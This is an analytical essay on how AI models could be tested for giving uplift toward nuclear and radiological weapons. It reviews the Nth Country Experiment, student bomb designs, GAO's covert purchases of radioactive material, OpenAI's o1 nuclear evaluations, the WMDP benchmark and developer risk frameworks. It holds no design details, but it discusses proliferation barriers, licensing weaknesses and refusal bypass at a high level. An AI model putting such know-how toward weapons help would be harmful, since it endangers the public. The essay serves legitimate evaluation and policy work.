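Only Livermore's own staff judged the design. Eby and Germain compared the participants' predictions with the laboratory's detailed calculations, which used computer programs the participants had never had. Both were highly competent and had access to the secret answers, but they worked for the organisation that had set the exercise. They also had only one design to judge, so they could not mark it blind against others.

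The Department of Energy deleted much of Eby and Germain's critique. The laboratory's calculations "disagree with both" of two numbers the participants had given, but the numbers are deleted. Eby and Germain also found that the result was extremely sensitive to something the Department deleted, and concluded that confidence in the expected yield was "unwarranted". They gave another reason, also deleted, for caution in predicting the yield. In several places they complained that the participants had not explained their reasons.

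The participants were more confident and called their final design "credible without a test". Frank summed up the experiment in two statements and added a third about costs, but the Department removed all three. According to the National Security Archive, the experiment concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. The surviving text in Frank supports a narrower conclusion. The participants wrote that assessing how hard it would be for a country to develop a nuclear capability was "clearly outside the scope" of their part of the work.

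Eby and Germain doubted the yield the designers predicted, but the design could still have met the laboratory's standard, because a bomb can be much weaker than predicted and still be militarily significant. Readers cannot tell how much the disagreement mattered without knowing its size and direction.

In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein drew a more sceptical conclusion from the same fragments. He found no sign in the summary that anyone except the participants expected the design to work. American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had checked their equations against thousands of test explosions, and the three newcomers had nothing comparable. Wellerstein concluded that nobody had evidence the design was a success, though he did not claim to know it was a failure. He thought citing the experiment as proof that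 nuclear weapons are easy to design was unwarranted and perhaps misleading.

The best evidence against Wellerstein at the time was an old memory of Dobson's. Dobson told the *Guardian* in 2003 that Frank had taken the two men aside after their last briefing and said that the weapon "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein objected that the phrase was too vague to mean much. He suspected that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, but called this a hunch.

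Documents that the Archive published in January 2025 weaken his case. In an introduction to the briefings, which Dobson and colleagues reproduce, Frank told the audience which facts they could repeat outside the room. These included that the laboratory had carried out the experiment using only unclassified sources and that it had succeeded. Fulton called the design "workable", but he was repeating what he had heard at a briefing. Frank's statement is stronger evidence because he knew what the laboratory's calculations showed, although he had an interest in presenting his own project as a success. His audiences also included weapons designers at Los Alamos, the other main design laboratory, who were qualified to challenge him.

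There is now direct evidence that Livermore considered the experiment a success, but still no public evidence of what it meant by "success". Most plausibly, Livermore's designers expected the weapon to explode with considerable force, though not as the newcomers had predicted. That would fit Frank's statement, Dobson's memory and the surviving criticism, but the deleted pages could show otherwise.

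In the interviews, Dobson and Selden recalled that they did not learn whether the design would work until after their last briefing. But the new documents show that the laboratory gave them test results in April 1967, and that a section of the briefing covered how those results had affected their understanding. Perhaps the laboratory supplied only the measurements they had asked for and withheld its overall verdict.

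Dobson and Selden gave the briefings until the summer of 1968, in the style of a television news programme. Their audiences included the Central Intelligence Agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the State Department and the weapons laboratories. Frank asked these audiences not to reveal secrets through their questions, because the laboratory still wanted to keep the two men from learning them. The report lists more than 90 questions from the briefings, but the Department deleted most of the answers. The audiences asked, for example, whether the laboratory had been surprised by the success and whether any document had been particularly misleading.

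In September 1968 the laboratory began letting the two men talk freely with its designers. Selden then joined its fission weapon group and, after almost half a year there, wrote an epilogue about the experiment. The Department deleted nearly all of the epilogue, which may be some of the best evidence about what the newcomers had and had not understood, because Selden could by then judge his own beginner's work as a professional.

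Frank's rule for the briefings was that the experiment's success was public and almost any further detail was Secret. As a result, people still disagree almost 60 years later about what a one-word verdict meant. A government agency that tests an AI model with cleared graders might well adopt a similar rule.

### What one team can show

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) gives the popular version of the story, in which the Pentagon launched the experiment and the three physicists showed that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. In this version, the limiting factor was therefore nuclear material, not scientific knowledge. The article is mistaken about the Pentagon, since the experiment was run at Livermore, which belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Burr corrected a similar mistake in 2003, when the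 *Guardian* credited the Army.

The experiment could not have shown that materials are the biggest barrier, because its rules assumed that the country already had them. The conclusion may well be true, though, and the National Security Archive shares it.

"Any country" is also too broad. Three people took part, but they produced one design together, so the sample is a single team. If only one in 20 such teams could succeed, a single attempt would still have a 5% chance of success. By the usual statistical standard, the experiment therefore rules out only success rates below 5%. That is enough to answer the question in the operating rules, but a baseline somewhere between 5% and 100% is of little use for calculating uplift.

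The laboratory also observed only one team, under one set of conditions, with no comparison group. An AI evaluator can therefore use the result only as evidence about the baseline. The result does not show how much Livermore's computers helped, because no team worked without them.

Repeating the exercise today with a language model would measure the model's effect only if a second group, also recruited now, worked without it. If a new team with the model finished in one person-year, two less than the original team, the model might not account for the whole difference. The new team would also have faster computers, search engines and six more decades of published science, and its members might be more or less able than Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden. Conditions had already changed before the original experiment began in 1964. The Livermore physicists noted that, unlike the scientists of the Second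 World War, they had known from the start that a bomb was possible and could read nearly two decades of later research.

Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment did not test the skills that people learn by making things. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes how Livermore's first two test weapons failed after the laboratory was founded in 1952, even though its designers had access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge. They had deliberately tried unfamiliar designs, so inexperience may not be the whole explanation. Dennis estimates that American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such people at the height of the Cold War. He expects a lack of practical skill to cause more early failures, higher costs and delay, but does not think it would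 usually stop a weapons programme.

The experiment is also a poor guide to terrorism. Wellerstein points out that terrorists could cause mass death with an explosion too small to meet Livermore's standard, and that they would have little reason to take on the problem the three physicists chose. Selden later said that a terrorist group could develop a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had plenty of resources. By then he had spent a career in weapons work, so his opinion drew on much more than the experiment.

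### Using it to plan an AI evaluation

If Livermore's verdict was right, excellent physicists with years to spare and expert support may usually succeed without a model. Their success rate would then have little room to rise, and a test would find almost no uplift even from a very capable model. The same model might make a large difference to people with less training, or to good physicists with only a few months. Evaluators should therefore measure time as well as success, and recruit people at several levels of skill.

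The participants' complaints suggest other kinds of help to measure. They had trouble finding the right questions, had nobody to argue with, and held back requests out of embarrassment. A chatbot could plausibly help with all of these, even if it had no secret information and supplied no facts missing from the library. A test that only measured whether the model could answer difficult questions would miss this help, because the evaluator would already have chosen the questions.

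Livermore's legal arrangement would also work for an AI trial. The laboratory gave its participants security clearances before they began, kept secrets from them, and had cleared experts judge the result. An evaluator could treat two groups this way and give only one of them a model, running it on a classified system in case its answers turned out to be secret. This would be harder than it was for Livermore, which had only three participants, because a trial large enough to detect a moderate uplift would require vetting about 300 people and keeping secrets from them.

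## What did later tests of outsiders add?

In the Nth Country Experiment, the newcomers had doctorates, years to work and the help of a weapons laboratory. In the 1970s, two students with far fewer advantages tried to design a weapon, and both attracted wide publicity. Advisers to Congress and a group of former weapons designers then gave their opinions on what a small group could achieve. For radiological weapons, government investigators tried to buy radioactive material they should not have been able to get, and published whether they succeeded.

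### Two student designs

Both student projects grew out of warnings by Theodore Taylor, who had designed nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. Taylor argued that the important secrets had long been public, so the only real barrier to building a crude bomb was getting the nuclear material. He wanted governments to guard that material better.

The American television series NOVA took up his argument in GBH's *The Plutonium Connection* (1975), for which a 20-year-old student designed a bomb from unclassified information. The University of Utah library lists the film as Angier's *Plutonium Connection* (1975), after its producer, and describes the student as developing a bomb "with materials which are readily available". But the student had only produced a design on paper, and plutonium was not readily available. These catalogue entries are good evidence of what the producers wanted to find out, but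 not that the design would have worked.

Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), may have seen this design or one like it. In a statement that Taylor read aloud for him, printed in CCNR's *The Peaceful Atom*, Feld imagined terrorists sending the mayor of Boston a bomb diagram that resembled one an MIT student had drawn "for fun" about a year before. Feld was warning about missing plutonium, so his story is weak evidence of the quality of the student's work.

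The better-known student is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton physics undergraduate. Lange writes in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, an article for Princeton's alumni magazine, that Phillips attended a seminar on arms control taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Phillips called himself an average or below-average student and thought this made him a good test of Taylor's argument, because if he could design a workable bomb, almost any intelligent person could.

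Dyson agreed to advise Phillips but refused to give him any classified information. Phillips relied on public information and his own calculations, and handed in his paper in May 1976. Dyson gave it an A and took it out of circulation.

Much of what journalists later wrote about the paper is unreliable. The FBI never seized it, although Xataka On's *A Princeton Student Wrote a Paper in 1977* reports that it did. Someone from the Pakistani embassy asked for a copy, and Phillips refused and went to the FBI himself. Time reported that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap him and that the federal government had to classify the paper. Some newspapers implied that he had built a bomb.

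Experts disagreed about the design. Xataka On reports that a physicist, Frank Chilton, considered it feasible. Dyson wrote in his memoirs that the drawing was "far too sketchy" for it to be meaningful to ask whether it would explode, but he was alarmed by how quickly a 20-year-old had gathered the information. Dyson's opinion deserves more weight, because he had supervised the work and gave a reason. But secrecy may distort the public record of such opinions, because an expert with a clearance could freely say the design was too vague to judge but would have risked breaking the law by saying it would work.

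The A was therefore a grade for undergraduate research, not an assessment of whether the weapon would work. Phillips showed that one student could easily find a lot of relevant public information. It is still unknown whether he could turn it into a working design. *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge*, an essay in Fast Company, argues that language models can now do what Phillips did, but faster and on a larger scale. That is plausible for gathering information, the part that worried Dyson. An evaluator would have to grade separately whether a model also helps with design.

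An evaluator can't infer a success rate from these two students, because students who tried the same thing and gave up did not appear on television. The famous cases would look much the same whether most students could do it or hardly any could.

### The 1977 assessment

In June 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that advised Congress, published *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards*, a study three senators had requested. It included a judgement on what terrorists could do. J. Carson Mark of Los Alamos chaired the study's five-member task force on nuclear weapons. The other members were Taylor, Thomas Cook of the Sandia weapons laboratory, the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky, and Robert Selden, one of the newcomers in the Livermore experiment.

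The Office of Technology Assessment concluded, without asking anyone to attempt a design, that a small group with no access to secrets "could possibly design and build a crude nuclear explosive device", given the nuclear material and a fraction of a million dollars. The group would need someone who could find and understand technical literature in several fields, as well as a versatile technician. They probably could not predict the size of the explosion accurately, the device might fail completely, and a careless member might die. Still, the Office saw a "clear possibility" that a clever and competent group would get a significant nuclear explosion.

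In the same study, the Office estimated that a national programme would need more than a dozen very competent people, about two years and a few tens of millions of dollars, not counting the nuclear material. These requirements were higher than those for a terrorist group because the Office assumed that a government would want weapons with predictable and reliable yields, while terrorists might settle for any large nuclear explosion. Evaluators of AI models also have to choose between these standards. A model could help a group reach the lower standard and be of little use for the higher one, so a claim about uplift means little unless the evaluators say which standard they used.

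The judgement also did not cover the difficulty of getting the material. The Office separately thought it would be "extremely difficult, verging on impossible" for a terrorist group to make weapons material from the fuel of ordinary power reactors, unless industry adopted some of the fuel-processing plans then under discussion.

Newspapers dropped some of these qualifications. In an article in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, the journalist wrote that a few terrorists could build a successful but crude bomb, and gave the more careful wording later.

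Even the careful wording is hard to use as a baseline, because "could possibly" might mean that one group in three would succeed, or one in a thousand. The experts had access to classified knowledge, and readers could not tell how much their judgement depended on it. The Office also did not claim to know whether terrorists would try, and its chapter *The Non-State Adversary* records "substantial disagreement among experts" on that point. US officials had counted 288 threats and violent incidents connected with nuclear facilities or offices between 1969 and 1975, but 240 of them were bomb threats. The Office knew of no group that had tried to get material for a nuclear bomb.

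### The former designers' paper and its critics

Mark and Taylor returned to the subject in 1987 with three other veterans of the weapons programme, Eugene Eyster, William Maraman and Jacob Wechsler. Their paper, *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?*, is probably the most detailed public answer by people who had done the work. Like the 1977 study, it relies on expert judgement and reports no experiment.

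The five distinguished between crude and sophisticated weapons. They thought a "fly-by-night terrorist group" could not produce a sophisticated one, because that would take resources, facilities and an established workplace over a long period, though they could imagine a hostile government providing these and training a team. They did not rule out a crude weapon but stressed how much could go wrong. A group would need enough nuclear material and would have to work with it safely, and the finished device might not behave as predicted.

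People have quoted the paper to support stronger claims than it makes. For example, *Nuclear Devices Are Beyond the Abilities of Terrorists*, a set of student debating notes from the University of Vermont, puts the paper's passage about sophisticated weapons under a heading that covers every kind of weapon.

The paper also provides less independent confirmation than it seems to. Taylor's warnings inspired both student projects, he sat on the 1977 task force, and he was one of the five authors in 1987. Mark took part in both expert judgements. Both men knew the subject extremely well, but agreement between two panels that share their leading members is not much better evidence than a single panel's opinion.

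Scholars have disagreed about the difficulty ever since, most openly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Bunn and Wier (2005), in *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism*, argued that a small but resourceful group could "very plausibly" design and build at least a crude bomb. A year later, in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, they added that this might be among the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt, but they saw little reason to be confident that a highly capable group with the material would fail.

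Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis, two other specialists in nuclear weapons policy, went further and imagined a project with 19 trained people, a year of work and a $10 million budget. Waterman (2006), in *No Real Terror A-Bomb Threat*, put their scenario to sceptics. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert, called it "super-optimistic". He doubted that a terrorist organisation could recruit an excellent specialist in each of a dozen or more fields, and counted at least a dozen points at which something would probably go wrong and end the project. George Smith, a weapons analyst, thought that Zimmerman and Lewis had neglected technical problems that the 1987 paper addressed. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a review essay published the same year in the *Journal of Conflict Studies*, accused leading authors of exaggerating the threat to overcome complacency, though its author also wanted urgent action.

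Leitenberg thought such a project would very likely fail, and Bunn and Wier thought nobody could be confident that it would fail. Someone who put the chance of success at one in ten could agree with both. Zimmerman and Lewis accepted that the work would be neither easy nor cheap, and called getting enough nuclear material the most important obstacle.

Leitenberg's dozen points of failure also show why informed people can end up far apart. Suppose that a project has 12 steps, that all of them must succeed, and that each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

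P(project succeeds) = *p*¹²

If *p* is 95%, the project has about a 54% chance of success. If *p* is 80%, the chance falls to 7%, and at 60% it is about 0.2%. Two experts who differ modestly about the chance of success at each step would therefore differ greatly about the chance for the whole project. Success is more likely than the formula implies, because the steps are not independent (a good team will tend to do well at most of them) and a team can sometimes repeat a step that fails.

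The same arithmetic applies to help from an AI model. If a model raised the chance of success at each of the 12 steps from 80% to 90%, it would raise the chance for the whole project from 7% to 28%. But if it helped with 11 steps and the group could not do the twelfth at all, the project would still fail. Evaluators who test a model on separate questions cannot tell which case applies unless they know the hardest steps, which are often secret for nuclear weapons.

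### Covert tests of licensing

The best public evidence about radiological weapons concerns how well governments control the material. In the United States, buying dangerous radioactive sources requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has an agreement with the NRC to license users. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has sent investigators to test whether people with no right to the material could get it.

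GAO found weaknesses in the system in a 2007 investigation, tested it again in 2015 and reported the results in July 2016. The controls worked in two cases out of three, according to passages of GAO's report quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Investigators Fool U.S. Nuke Agency Into Providing Material for ‘Dirty Bomb’*. In the third case, the investigators obtained a licence and found sellers who committed to supplying a quantity "considered attractive" for a dirty bomb. The article's headline overstates this result, because GAO reported commitments to sell, not a delivery. GAO made three recommendations about licensing and tracking material, according to a later NRC status report.

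The next investigation, in 2021 and 2022, tested border controls and whether the NRC and the states had fixed the earlier weaknesses. NRC staff learned of it in March 2022, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, and GAO published its findings on July 14. This time the investigators obtained radioactive material. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* recommended that the NRC immediately require sellers to verify more licences with the authorities responsible for them, and that it add security features to the licensing process. GAO put further details of the investigation in a separate version marked "Official Use Only".

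The NRC accepted the problem. It told GAO in formal comments on the draft that it took the recommendations seriously, and it proposed new rules to strengthen licensing. The Commission's chair described further steps in a letter of January 11, 2023 (NRC, 2023). GAO had warned that the weaknesses would remain until new rules were in force.

By 2024, the NRC had failed to carry out 11 of the 18 recommendations on dirty bombs that GAO had made since 2012, according to FEDagent's *GAO Wants Congress to Force NRC to Act on “Dirty Bomb” Recommendations*. So GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the NRC to tighten its licensing and tracking, and to take social and economic damage into account when it writes rules. Gardner, reporting for Reuters, quotes GAO as saying that the NRC had "no plans" to close the gaps GAO's investigators had found. The NRC replied that it still considered prompt deaths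 and direct radiation injuries to be the main consequences of concern.

GAO and the NRC disagreed about how much harm a dirty bomb would do. A dirty bomb might kill few people with radiation and still contaminate part of a city, and GAO put the possible damage at more than $30 billion. Stricter controls on less dangerous material may not justify their cost if only immediate deaths and injuries count, but they may if the cost of abandoning a business district counts too. GAO has the stronger argument, since disruption is much of the reason to fear a dirty bomb. But its covert tests could not settle the disagreement, because they showed only that someone could get the material.

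### Paper designs and observed purchases

A reader with no knowledge of physics can understand what counted as success in the licensing tests. An official issued a licence or refused it, and a seller supplied the material or did not. The NRC could check these facts against licensing records and had good reason to challenge any errors. To judge the student designs and the Livermore design, someone had to predict whether an unbuilt device would work, and the people best able to make that prediction could not explain it in public.

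Almost any careful observer can tell whether a purchase went through, so grading errors would hardly distort a measurement of uplift in making purchases. They could badly distort a measurement of uplift in weapon design if the grader lacks secret knowledge.

Disclosing whether a test purchase succeeded also reveals less information of lasting use than confirming a weapon design does. GAO did reveal to criminals that weaknesses existed, and in 2022 it published before the NRC had put new rules in place. But once a regulator closes a gap in its licensing system, a description of that gap is of little use. The physics that makes a weapon design work doesn't change, so confirming that a design is correct could remain dangerous for as long as people keep copies of it.

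The three licensing tests in 2015 showed that the controls could fail, but were too few to estimate how often. The controls failed once, so the usual 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 91%. GAO's investigators were also government professionals who didn't have a criminal's fear of arrest, so an ordinary criminal might do worse. The investigators tried only to buy material, and didn't attempt the later steps towards a radiological weapon.

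GAO was measuring the strength of the controls, so it didn't need a comparison group. A test of what an AI model adds would need one group with the model and one without, both attempting the same observable task under legal supervision. That approach suits questions about the security of facilities and materials, which some AI tests already address, but not weapon design, because only a nuclear explosion would show whether a design works.

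## What can be tested without access to secrets?

An AI developer with no cleared staff can still test a model on questions about nuclear engineering, radiation and security whose answers are public. Evaluators call this a proxy test, because they hope that a model's score on public questions rises and falls with its ability to give dangerous help. Developers also use proxies for biological and chemical weapons, but for those they can find experts who are free to check how well the proxy predicts that ability. For nuclear weapons, the people who could check have clearances and can't share what they find.

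### OpenAI's nuclear tests

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran three tests on a model called o1, which it released in December 2024. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), Jake Hecla wrote the questions for two of them. Hecla is a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a doctorate in nuclear engineering. One set covers nuclear engineering in general, with an emphasis on subjects that matter for stopping the spread of weapons. The other requires calculations, connections between fields, and tacit knowledge, meaning practical know-how that people rarely write down. Its subjects run from radiation exposure to sabotage, theft and weapon development. (OpenAI announces nine topics and then lists ten.)

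For the third test, nine specialists talked with a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, repeats the multiple-choice tests but not the conversations. Deep research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and then writes reports, has the highest scores in that card.

| Test | Size | o1, December 2024 | GPT-4.5 card, February 2025 |
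|---|---|---|---|
| General nuclear knowledge | 222 multiple-choice questions | 20% above the older GPT-4o | Best score 77%, by deep research |
| Expert knowledge | 87 multiple-choice questions | 70% | GPT-4.5 9% above GPT-4o; best score 74%, by deep research |
| Conversations with specialists | 42 conversations | 32 rated Low risk, 10 Medium | Not included |

These scores are out of date, and current models would probably do much better. Once every model gets nearly everything right, a test can't be used to compare them.

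Even at the time, the numbers were hard to interpret. The four-point difference between o1 and deep research on the expert test is only three or four questions. If each question had four options, a model could score 70% by knowing 60% of the answers and guessing the rest. OpenAI calls GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o an "uplift", but this compares two models, not people working with and without a model. On a similar test of tacit knowledge in biology, the median expert got 57% and a consensus of experts got 80%. OpenAI reports no human scores for the nuclear questions, so readers can't tell whether a good student or a weapons inspector would get 70%.

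The conversations came closer to real misuse because the specialists could ask follow-up questions. The specialists had experience in industry and government, and they passed a 20-question quiz on OpenAI's risk levels before rating each conversation Low, Medium, High or Critical. They initially rated four conversations High, and OpenAI sent those to additional experts, who lowered all four to Medium or Low. Conversations with lower ratings did not get this second review, so the procedure could not correct ratings that were too low.

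OpenAI's final "Low" rating was for the released version of o1, which refused every prompt that had led to a Medium or High rating. The final rating therefore depended partly on determined users being unable to bypass those refusals. Safety training hardly changed o1's score on the 87 expert questions, which suggests that the released model still had the knowledge.

OpenAI tested o1 without classified information or Restricted Data, which it said limited its ability to assess certain steps towards a weapon. As far as it could test, it believed o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but it said a comprehensive evaluation "will require collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy". In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI added that nuclear material and the plants that make it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide. That is reasonable, but it applies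 equally to every model, however capable, so it isn't a finding about GPT-4.5.

### A public benchmark with no nuclear questions

A shared public test would at least let outsiders compare developers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The initials stand for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, but none of its sections covers nuclear or radiological weapons. It has 1,520 questions on biology, 412 on chemistry and 2,225 on cybersecurity. (The conference version, also called *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), has 3,668 questions on the same three subjects.)

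Li and colleagues mention radiological and nuclear weapons in their introduction, among the dangers that the White House wants studied. They then explain how an attacker might use AI in each of the other three fields, but don't say why they cover only those three. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that brought the project's experts together, doesn't explain the omission in its announcement of the benchmark either.

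Secrecy is the obvious guess, and how the team built the benchmark makes it plausible. The writers looked for questions that were close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous themselves, such as those about an earlier step or a neighbouring subject. Experts flagged any question they thought too sensitive, and two more experts checked every question in biology and chemistry. Lawyers then helped the team assess the benchmark against export-control rules. For nuclear questions, only people with clearances could have flagged reliably, and the writers would have learned from each flag which question came close to classified information.

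Li and colleagues also checked their proxy against 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive to publish and kept as a private test. They gave the public and private tests to two freely available models, before and after using a training method meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Each time, the models scored about the same on both tests. This is some evidence that the public questions are a fair substitute for the sensitive ones. But the check covered only two models, and comparing one multiple-choice test with another can't show that either predicts how much a model would help a person.

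An uncleared team could not safely repeat this check for nuclear weapons, because the private questions and their answers might be classified. NNSA staff could run a public test and a secret one on a dozen models, then publish a single figure for how closely the two sets of scores agree. Outsiders would then know how far to trust the public test, without learning whether any particular answer was right.

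### Two ways a proxy can mislead

Li and colleagues interpret high and low scores differently. They think a model that does badly on their questions probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, while one that does well may still be unable to put the pieces together. Whether this holds for a nuclear test depends on how often dangerous and harmless models would get the same score. By Bayes' rule:

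odds after the test = odds before × P(score if dangerous) / P(score if harmless)

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model could give real help. The test is mostly textbook physics, which almost every large model has been trained on, so 95% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones would score high. A high score raises the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 23%. A low score reduces it to 6%, which is reassuring, as Li and colleagues would expect.

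If the test omits some of the steps where a model could help, perhaps only 85% of dangerous models would score high. A low score would then reduce the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 16%, and a high score would raise it only to 21%. Evaluators would learn almost nothing from the test, though it would take the same effort to run.

Both errors are likely when a test of AI help with nuclear weapons relies on public material, because writers without clearances tend to use textbooks and have to guess where weapon-makers get stuck. A multiple-choice test would not measure whether a model helps people find the right questions, which the Livermore newcomers struggled to do. An overall score also does not show whether the model failed on the one step that a group could not manage alone.

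Evaluators who write an answer key from open literature can mark an answer as correct only if that literature supports it. Where the published accounts are wrong, a model that repeats them scores higher than one that works out the truth. A very capable model's score could therefore fall on the questions where it goes beyond public knowledge.

Harder and more specific questions would reduce the first error, and better coverage of the difficult steps would reduce the second. But the rule on compilation limits how far an uncleared team can go with either.

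### Developers narrow their scope

In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the "tracked" to the "research" category of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks. Biological and chemical weapons stayed in the tracked category. For a tracked category, OpenAI sets danger thresholds, tests each major new model against them and requires safeguards for any model that crosses one. For a research category, it promises to study the threat, work on ways of measuring it and share summaries of its findings "where feasible".

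OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI doesn't say which of these criteria nuclear weapons fail, but its explanation is mostly about measurement. It writes that making a working weapon takes significant, classified expertise, that the physical barriers are large, and that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context".

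A company's trouble measuring a risk doesn't make the risk smaller, so it is an uncomfortable reason for watching it less closely. But a threshold that nobody at the company could apply might reassure people without protecting them. OpenAI also said it would keep training its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons, test those refusals, and consult US officials about how to assess the risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected strongly to other parts of the new policy but wrote of this one, "I can live with that." He considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four threats.

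The explanation is much weaker for radiological weapons, because most of the relevant knowledge is openly available and OpenAI had already written questions about it. OpenAI says only that its nuclear work also informs its work on radiological weapons, and that it will prioritize nuclear risks because they are likely to be much more severe.

The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A better argument would have been that GAO's estimate for a dirty bomb, more than $30 billion, probably falls short of that.

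The laws on frontier AI set a lower bar. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's AI transparency law and the EU code of practice, covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A dirty bomb could easily meet that threshold, and the framework groups all four weapon types into a single category of risk. But OpenAI defines the top two of that category's three tiers in terms of biological and chemical threats. A model that gave someone real help with a nuclear weapon would therefore fall within the framework's scope but would not meet the definition of either higher tier.

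Anthropic's documents have split in a similar way. Its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had two thresholds that named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. A model would cross the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It would cross the higher one if it could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

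In December 2025, Anthropic announced a separate compliance framework for the California law and said it covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), followed two months later, and its weapons thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold keeps most of its earlier wording but omits radiological and nuclear weapons. The higher one now concerns expert-backed teams and catastrophes far worse than COVID-19.

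The new policy's introduction and table of thresholds give no specific reason for the removal. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and will deal with legal requirements in other documents. It also defines catastrophic risk by examples such as threats to human existence, which a dirty bomb would not pose. Anthropic may have thought that nuclear risk should be left to the cleared government staff who had tested its models, but that is a guess.

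Another threshold in the new policy might still cover nuclear weapons. It applies to AI that could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields. Anthropic lists weapons development as one of those fields, but for now it will evaluate models only on AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

Both companies kept nuclear and radiological weapons in their legal compliance documents but removed them from the thresholds they had set for themselves. The EU code groups these weapons with others in a single category, so a company that signs it can't easily leave them out. But a company can meet a duty to describe how it manages a risk without running a good test for it.

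xAI, the developer of the Grok models, chose not to test at all. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company says it does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities. It tested biology and chemistry with public benchmarks, including WMDP, where Grok 4 got between 83% and 88%. A developer that relies on WMDP inherits its gaps.

xAI's first reason is that governments restrict the relevant information, so models are less likely to have trained on it and less likely to repeat it. This is a fair point about repeating secrets, but not about working them out. The Livermore physicists had not read the secrets either.

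The second reason, that monitoring and controls make the ingredients of a nuclear weapon hard to get, is stronger. It does little to show that the radiological risk is low, since GAO's investigators bought radioactive material in 2022. xAI also relies on standing instructions for Grok to refuse such requests. It describes additional filters for biological and chemical weapons but none for nuclear ones. xAI may well be right that the risk was low in 2025, but without a test it would have trouble noticing if that changed.

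### Testing the protection of material instead

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposes that evaluators study the security of civilian nuclear facilities and materials instead of weapons. They would ask whether AI makes it easier for someone to steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) presents findings from workshops it held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts warned early on that it was hard to make progress without nuclear expertise and highly classified information, a problem the report says the civilian focus can "effectively" avoid.

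The Forum argues that a would-be attacker's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material rather than learning how to use it. Put as a formula:

P(weapon) = P(getting the material) × P(working weapon, given the material)

Suppose a group has a 1% chance of getting the material and, if it does, a 30% chance of making a weapon that works. Its overall chance is 0.3%. A model that doubled either of the first two numbers would double the overall chance. The Forum may be right about the main obstacle, but help with design could still matter.

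The Forum's argument is stronger as a claim about how much AI help could raise the risk. Help with design could at most raise the 30% to 100%, which would slightly more than triple the overall chance. Help with getting the material could in principle make the overall chance 100 times as high. If evaluators could run only one kind of test, this would be a good reason to test help with theft.

They would still run into secrecy. In the same update, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that much of the critical information about security procedures, weak points and threats is sensitive or classified, depending on the country and the facility. The Forum says that without this information, developers will find it hard to design good tests or decide what level of risk should worry them. Its proposal therefore only reduces the secrecy problem, but that may still be useful, because in some cases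 a regulator could share controlled information with an approved evaluator who has no clearance. Nuclear plant operators also have their own reasons to want the answer.

Evaluators could also invent a facility and write its layout, procedures and weaknesses themselves. They would then know the correct answers without learning anyone's secrets, and a model's output would not be a plan for attacking a real place. Making the facility realistic would be difficult, because designers who don't know how real sites protect themselves could make it much too easy or much too hard to attack, and people who do know might be unable to correct them.

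The reliability of such tests also depends on the task. Anyone can check whether a model got into a simulated network, but an expert would have to judge a written plan for a theft, as was the case with the Livermore design.

The Forum also suggests that testing and strengthening facilities may be a better focus than testing AI models. This is sensible advice for regulators, because better security would help regardless of what the models can do. It also benefits the Forum's members, who are AI developers and would otherwise have to test the models.

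### Help for governments

The Forum was thinking of thieves and saboteurs, but a government that wants nuclear weapons can try to produce its own material, which takes knowledge as well as equipment. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that language models may lower the knowledge barriers to both producing nuclear material and designing a weapon. If they are right, evaluators can't treat material and knowledge as separate obstacles when a state is involved.

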